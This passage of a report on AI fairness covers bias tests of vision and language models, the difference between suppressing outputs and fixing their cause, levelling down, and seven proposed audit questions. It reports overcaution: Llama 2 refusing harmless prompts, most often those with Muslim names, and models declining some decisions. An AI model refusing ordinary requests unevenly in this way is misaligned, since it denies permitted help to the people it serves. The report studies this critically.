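| SBBench | 80% | 83% | 100% |
| ModScan | 61% | 49% | 98% |
| VLA-gender | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| Pairs | 41% | 52% | 81% |
| The new harmless tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Refusing to rank strangers by intelligence is sensible, but it leaves almost no data for measuring bias. In the new test, the user attaches a photo, says it shows them, and asks for something unrelated to it. The model writes a story about an imaginary person, explains a term such as "linear algebra", or answers an exam question. The photos show people of different genders and races, but nothing in them reveals what the user knows or likes. Hirota and colleagues therefore treat any systematic difference between the responses to different groups as bias, with one exception. A character in a story may share the user's gender or race, but the character's job and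 education should not depend on either.

All 20 models tested showed differences. GPT-4o's stories, for example, more often featured mechanics for male users and nurses for female users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give White users more technical explanations of physics terms than it gave users of other races.

The researchers score such differences from 0 to 100. For two groups, the score is the gap between their shares of a given result. If 75 percent of the engineers in the stories appear for male users and 25 percent for female users, the score for "engineer" is 50. The reported scores are averages across gender and race.

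| Task | 16 open models | 4 proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Explanations | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Exam questions | 1.7 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 had the lowest racial score on stories (16.8) and almost the lowest gender score (14.5). Even an unbiased model would score above 0, because stories about an occupation rarely divide evenly between men and women. If an occupation appears in only 20 stories, chance gives it an average gender score of about 18. The stereotyped pattern of jobs is better evidence of bias than the size of the scores, since chance wouldn't consistently produce mechanics for men and nurses for women. On exam questions, GPT-5's gender score was 0.5, which is a difference of less than one question in 100 if it answered about 90 percent correctly.

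The new tasks avoid refusals but don't measure what the old tests were designed to measure. How a model treats a user who wants a story reveals little about what it would have written about a stranger's intelligence. Even among the three new tasks, a model's score on one hardly predicted its score on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. A developer who wants to know whether a tutoring app treats students equally should therefore test its explanations, rather than assume they are fair because its stories are. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but developers can repeat the test on any model that accepts pictures.

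### Passing a direct test and failing an indirect one

Text-only models can show a similar contrast. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 looked almost perfectly fair on ambiguous BBQ questions, answering 98 percent correctly by choosing the equivalent of "unknown". They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models two indirect tests for the same stereotypes.

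The first test adapts a method psychologists use to study associations people may not admit to. The researchers gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or groups next to each. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose "girl" or "boy" for 14 school subjects. It chose each word seven times. Five of the "girl" subjects were in arts and humanities, and five of the "boy" subjects were in science and math. The score adds the stereotyped share for each group and subtracts 1, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. If each kind of subject had been split evenly between the two words, the score would be 0. When the choice was "black" or "white", GPT-4 assigned all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive ones to "white", for the maximum score of 1.

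In the second test, the models made decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one. Across the eight models, the researchers found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in each test, though it was weaker in the decisions.

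The models never refused the word lists, but they refused to make 20 percent of the decisions, most often those about guilt and weapons. These refusals prevented some biased decisions, but they also meant that the decision scores covered only the other 80 percent.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast in several large models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They showed little stereotyping when asked directly and much more when asked indirectly. Safety training may contribute to this contrast. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that trained models often fail to represent race internally, which makes them more prone to stereotyped associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering can reduce this kind of bias.

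It is less clear what the indirect tests imply about real decisions. In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. But Bai and colleagues designed the decisions to resemble the word lists, which makes a link more likely, and they acknowledge that the result may not apply as well elsewhere. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it had to divide two roles between two people. For example, it said yes 91 percent of the time when asked whether female students should study science. A hiring manager who compares two candidates may therefore get more biased advice than one who asks about each candidate separately.

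The word lists also have no "unknown" option, so a model that only slightly favors one pairing may choose it every time. A score of 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a strong association. The researchers also caution against comparing their scores directly with people's, because the human test measures reaction times.

A broader objection is that language models accept so many prompts that someone can nearly always find a few that reveal bias. Jessica (2024) raises it against an earlier version of the study by Bai and colleagues in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog. She suggests giving more weight to tasks people are likely to use models for, such as ranking job applications, and asking whether the model does better or worse than people working alone. A company that plans to rank applicants with a model would learn more from realistic applications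 that differ only in the applicant's group, with refusals counted separately for each group, than from BBQ or a word list.

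## What should decide whether suppression counts as a fix?

Quality managers in factories and laboratories distinguish stopping a fault from removing its cause. ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary, calls the first a correction and the second a corrective action, as ANSI's *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action* explains. The 2015 edition defines a correction as "an action to eliminate a detected nonconformity", where a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. A corrective action eliminates the cause so that the failure doesn't happen again. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and modifies some definitions, so anyone applying the standard formally should check the current text.

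Throwing away a cracked part is a correction, while adjusting the machine that produced it is a corrective action. Quality Digest lists scrapping and rejecting an item among its examples of corrections. Suppression is usually a correction too, because it keeps a bad output from the user but doesn't change the model. It is also wasteful. An inspector scraps a part after finding a crack, but a confidence threshold discards every low-confidence prediction, including many correct ones.

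Corrections are often necessary. ANSI notes that a correction can stop a fault from reaching customers while the organisation looks for the cause. Google was right to remove an offensive tag within days, without waiting for a better model. But in ANSI's account, the organisation then analyses the cause, takes corrective action and reviews whether it worked. For a classifier, that review would include measuring full-coverage accuracy again.

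*Preventive action*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), quotes the 2015 ISO definition, which requires a preventive action to eliminate the cause of a potential fault. Suppressing more outputs in advance isn't prevention in this sense either, because blocking "baboon" before anyone complains leaves the cause in place, just as blocking "gorilla" did.

### Equality that helps nobody

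Suppose a screening model finds 90 of every 100 cancers in group A and 70 of every 100 in group B. Its developers could close the gap by making the model find 20 more in group B or miss 20 more in group A. The second option makes some people worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down because researchers define fairness as a small gap between groups. In cancer screening, which they also use as an example, the gap is zero whether the model finds 90 cancers in each group or 70, so reporting only the gap hides who is harmed. They object that levelling down can also stigmatise people, weaken solidarity, show unequal concern for people's interests, and waste a chance to improve life for the disadvantaged group.

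Suppression makes levelling down easy. In the photograph example, the model answered 75 percent of group A's cases and 50 percent of group B's. The developers could equalise coverage by withholding 20 more of group A's answers. Group B would gain nothing, and group A would lose about 19 correct answers if the developers chose the 20 at random.

Advertising provides a similar example. Under a US legal settlement, Meta changed its delivery of ads for opportunities such as housing so that the people who see an ad more closely resemble those eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the measures in the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so the ads reached fewer people. If an ad used to reach 600 men and 400 women and now reaches 400 of each, it reaches both groups equally, but no more women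 see it than before. The settlement doesn't require the total number of people reached to stay the same.

### Replies to the objection

People who think inequality is bad in itself can reply that other things are bad too. On this pluralist view, missing 20 more cancers in group A is better in one respect, because it makes the groups equal, but much worse overall. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) calls this the standard reply and argues that it is inadequate.

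Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, accepts that most egalitarians are pluralists but argues that the objection still leaves inequality with very little weight if we measure it by adding up the gaps in welfare between every pair of people. Suppose one person has 10 units of welfare and 1,000 others have 5 each. Taking one unit from the first person helps nobody but reduces the sum of the gaps by 1,000. To avoid calling this an improvement overall, we would have to count a unit of inequality as less than a thousandth of a unit of welfare. Equality alone is therefore a weak reason to withhold a good answer from one group because another group doesn't get one.

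A better defence of suppression is that it often helps someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes relational egalitarians, who care more about whether people treat each other as equals than about who has how much. In their view, people have a legitimate complaint when others cast them as inferior, for instance by portraying them as animals. Spreading such treatment evenly doesn't make it acceptable, so Google could not have fixed its app by making it mislabel white people equally often. When Google deleted the tag, other users lost a way to find their zoo pictures, but this wasn't levelling down, because it spared some people a serious insult.

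Mittelstadt and colleagues make exceptions for an organisation that suspends a system temporarily or decides not to release a model that works badly. Limited resources can also make some losses unavoidable, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these losses from levelling down caused by the fairness method. If a hospital can do only 100 follow-up scans a month, 10 more for group B means 10 fewer for group A. Human review of the cases a model declines is limited in the same way.

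Where no such limit applies, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" with minimum rate constraints. Developers set a level of performance that the model must reach for every group, instead of a maximum gap between groups. The software toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) supports this approach. In one demonstration on skin images, it requires the model to detect at least 70 percent of the true cases in each group (a recall of 0.7). A model could meet any minimum recall by flagging everyone, so developers also need to limit false alarms.

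They must also choose what to put a minimum on. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) observes that "levelling up" doesn't specify this, just as "equality" doesn't specify what should be equal. In a police face search, requiring that a minimum share of suspects be found would favour a lower match threshold, while capping the rate of false matches would favour a higher one.

### Seven questions

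Based on the arguments above and the evidence from earlier sections, this report proposes seven questions to ask about any suppression. No standards body has adopted them.

1. Was the output legitimate in the first place? If a label is a slur, or no photograph can support it, removing it is a complete remedy for that label. Google and Microsoft reasoned this way about gender and emotions, as did the researchers who removed categories from ImageNet.
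2. Did full-coverage accuracy improve for the harmed group? Jones and colleagues showed that abstention can raise average accuracy while the worst group's accuracy falls, so better answers on average aren't enough.
3. Do the developers report coverage and refusals for each group? This follows the two-channel audit that Kashif and colleagues recommend. It also answers the complaint by Mittelstadt and colleagues that a gap alone hides who is harmed.
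4. Is the fallback at least as good for the people whose cases the model declines? Madras and colleagues built their method on this comparison, and the clinicians who missed more treatments after a deferral show why it matters.
5. Which correct outputs did people lose, and who lost them? The redistribution score that Haruna and colleagues used for CLIP, for example, ignored the losses of young women.
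6. Would the fault return if the developers lifted the suppression? This is the difference between a correction and a corrective action. In CLIP, for example, restoring the deleted description would undo old women's gain in accuracy.
7. Does the repair have a date and an owner? ANSI describes a correction as something an organisation can use while it looks for the cause, and Mittelstadt and colleagues make an exception for suspensions that are temporary. Without a date or a person responsible, a temporary measure can last indefinitely.

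The table applies the questions to four earlier cases. The police column covers the higher threshold that police chiefs adopted and then abandoned, and the Llama 2 column covers harmless prompts.

| | Google Photos label | Police threshold | Llama 2's refusals | Removed gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate output? | Not for people, but yes for real apes | Yes, as a lead, though weak matches are unreliable | Yes | No, in Google's view |
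| Better full-coverage accuracy? | Unknown outside Google | No, the software stayed the same | Unknown | Doesn't apply |
| Rates by group? | Not public | From laboratory tests | From outside researchers | The same rule covers everyone |
| Fallback as good? | Usually for people, not for apes | Yes for innocent people on file, unclear for investigations | No | Correct but less detailed |
| Correct outputs lost | Tags on pictures of apes | Some right matches | Ordinary answers, most often with Muslim names | Labels that matched a person's gender |
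| Would the fault return? | Unknown outside Google | Yes | Probably | Yes, because the label itself is the fault |
| Date and owner? | A promise in 2015, with no known date | New software on order, with no fixed date for its use | None known | None needed |
| Result | A justified stopgap, not a proven repair | A justified stopgap | Not a fix | A fix for these labels only |

The case for the Google Photos deletion has weakened with time because outsiders still have no evidence of a repair. Google could settle the question by letting an independent auditor run the model without the filter on pictures of people with different skin tones and publish how often the hidden label was the model's top prediction.

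Llama 2's safety training prevented harmful answers, but it also caused harmful refusals and uneven service. Refusing hateful requests about Muslims would get a different result in the table, because the suppressed outputs weren't legitimate.

### When the answers conflict

The first test should be whether the output is legitimate. If a photograph can't show someone's gender, a developer can't make the label accurate, and suppressing it only removes a guess. The opposing view is that a guess can still be useful, for example to someone searching a large archive, and that users can decide how far to trust it. That argument is fair when a wrong guess harms the user, but weaker when it harms the person in the picture.

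When an output is legitimate, the severity of the harm should matter more than the number of lost outputs. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied how people react to errors in image search. Participants, especially women, found errors that reinforced gender stereotypes more harmful than other errors, although these errors barely changed participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. A developer who only counts errors would miss this difference.

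But felt harm isn't a sufficient guide. Wang and colleagues also found that certain errors that went against stereotypes felt worse to men, possibly because the men saw them as a threat to their masculinity. A developer who aimed to minimise felt harm would have to prioritise those errors, even though preventing them might do little for equality. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should also consider who feels the harm and why.

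The police threshold is the hardest of the four cases, because mistakes in both directions can be severe. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, while a missed match can leave an offender free to hurt someone else. A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the weight we give to each. Let F be the fall in the false match rate when the threshold rises, M the fall in the share of suspects found, and k how many times worse a missed match is than a false one. The higher threshold does less harm as long as the share of suspects who are in the database is below

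F / (F + kM).

In the National Physical Laboratory's results, M is 2.4 percentage points for a rise from 0.70 to 0.85. F is 11.6 points in searches for white people and 50.4 points in searches for Black people.

| How much worse a missed match is | Break-even share, white suspects | Break-even share, Black suspects |
|---|---|---|
| The same (k = 1) | 83% | 95% |
| Five times worse (k = 5) | 49% | 81% |

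If the two mistakes are equally bad, the higher threshold is better unless the great majority of suspects are already on file. Someone who thinks a missed match is five times worse than a false one could reasonably prefer the lower threshold for white suspects if more than half of them are on file. Blurred CCTV pictures would also make M larger than it was in the laboratory, which strengthens the case for the lower threshold. Officers check matches before acting, but they can also follow other leads when a search finds nothing. An innocent person on file has no similar way to avoid suspicion once an officer trusts a false match, so the higher threshold seems the better default until police measure how many useful leads they lose by using it.

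For loans and diagnoses, the quality of the fallback should usually matter more than progress on a repair, because a patient who needs a scan read today won't benefit from a better model next year. If a human can read the scan as well and as quickly, permanent abstention may be acceptable. ANSI advises making corrective actions proportional to the impact of the fault, so a cheque reader that passes a few smudged digits to a clerk may not be worth improving.

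The opposing view is that a good fallback removes the pressure to repair the model. The clerk's work costs money, and a bank or hospital that later cuts staff may leave the same group with worse service. Regular reports of waiting times and decisions by group would reveal this, so they are more important when the fallback is permanent.

### What regulators require

No standard or regulation from 2025 or 2026 seems to require developers in general to report coverage or refusal rates by group. ISO 9000 only defines terms. The duty that South Wales Police breached requires UK public bodies to consider equality, but it doesn't specify which rates to measure. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* recommends that future regulation of ad delivery explicitly address levelling down, which the Meta settlement did not do.

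A rule that required companies to report only the accuracy of their answers for each group would leave a loophole. In the photograph example, a company could report truthfully without revealing that half of group B got no answer. A more useful rule would require companies to report full-coverage accuracy, coverage and selective accuracy for each group. For generative models, it would require separate refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests.

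For classifiers, producing these figures needn't take much more work than producing selective accuracy alone. The developer already has a labelled test set and only needs to keep the predictions that the threshold would have hidden. Measuring the fallback takes more work, because someone has to find out what happened to the declined cases.
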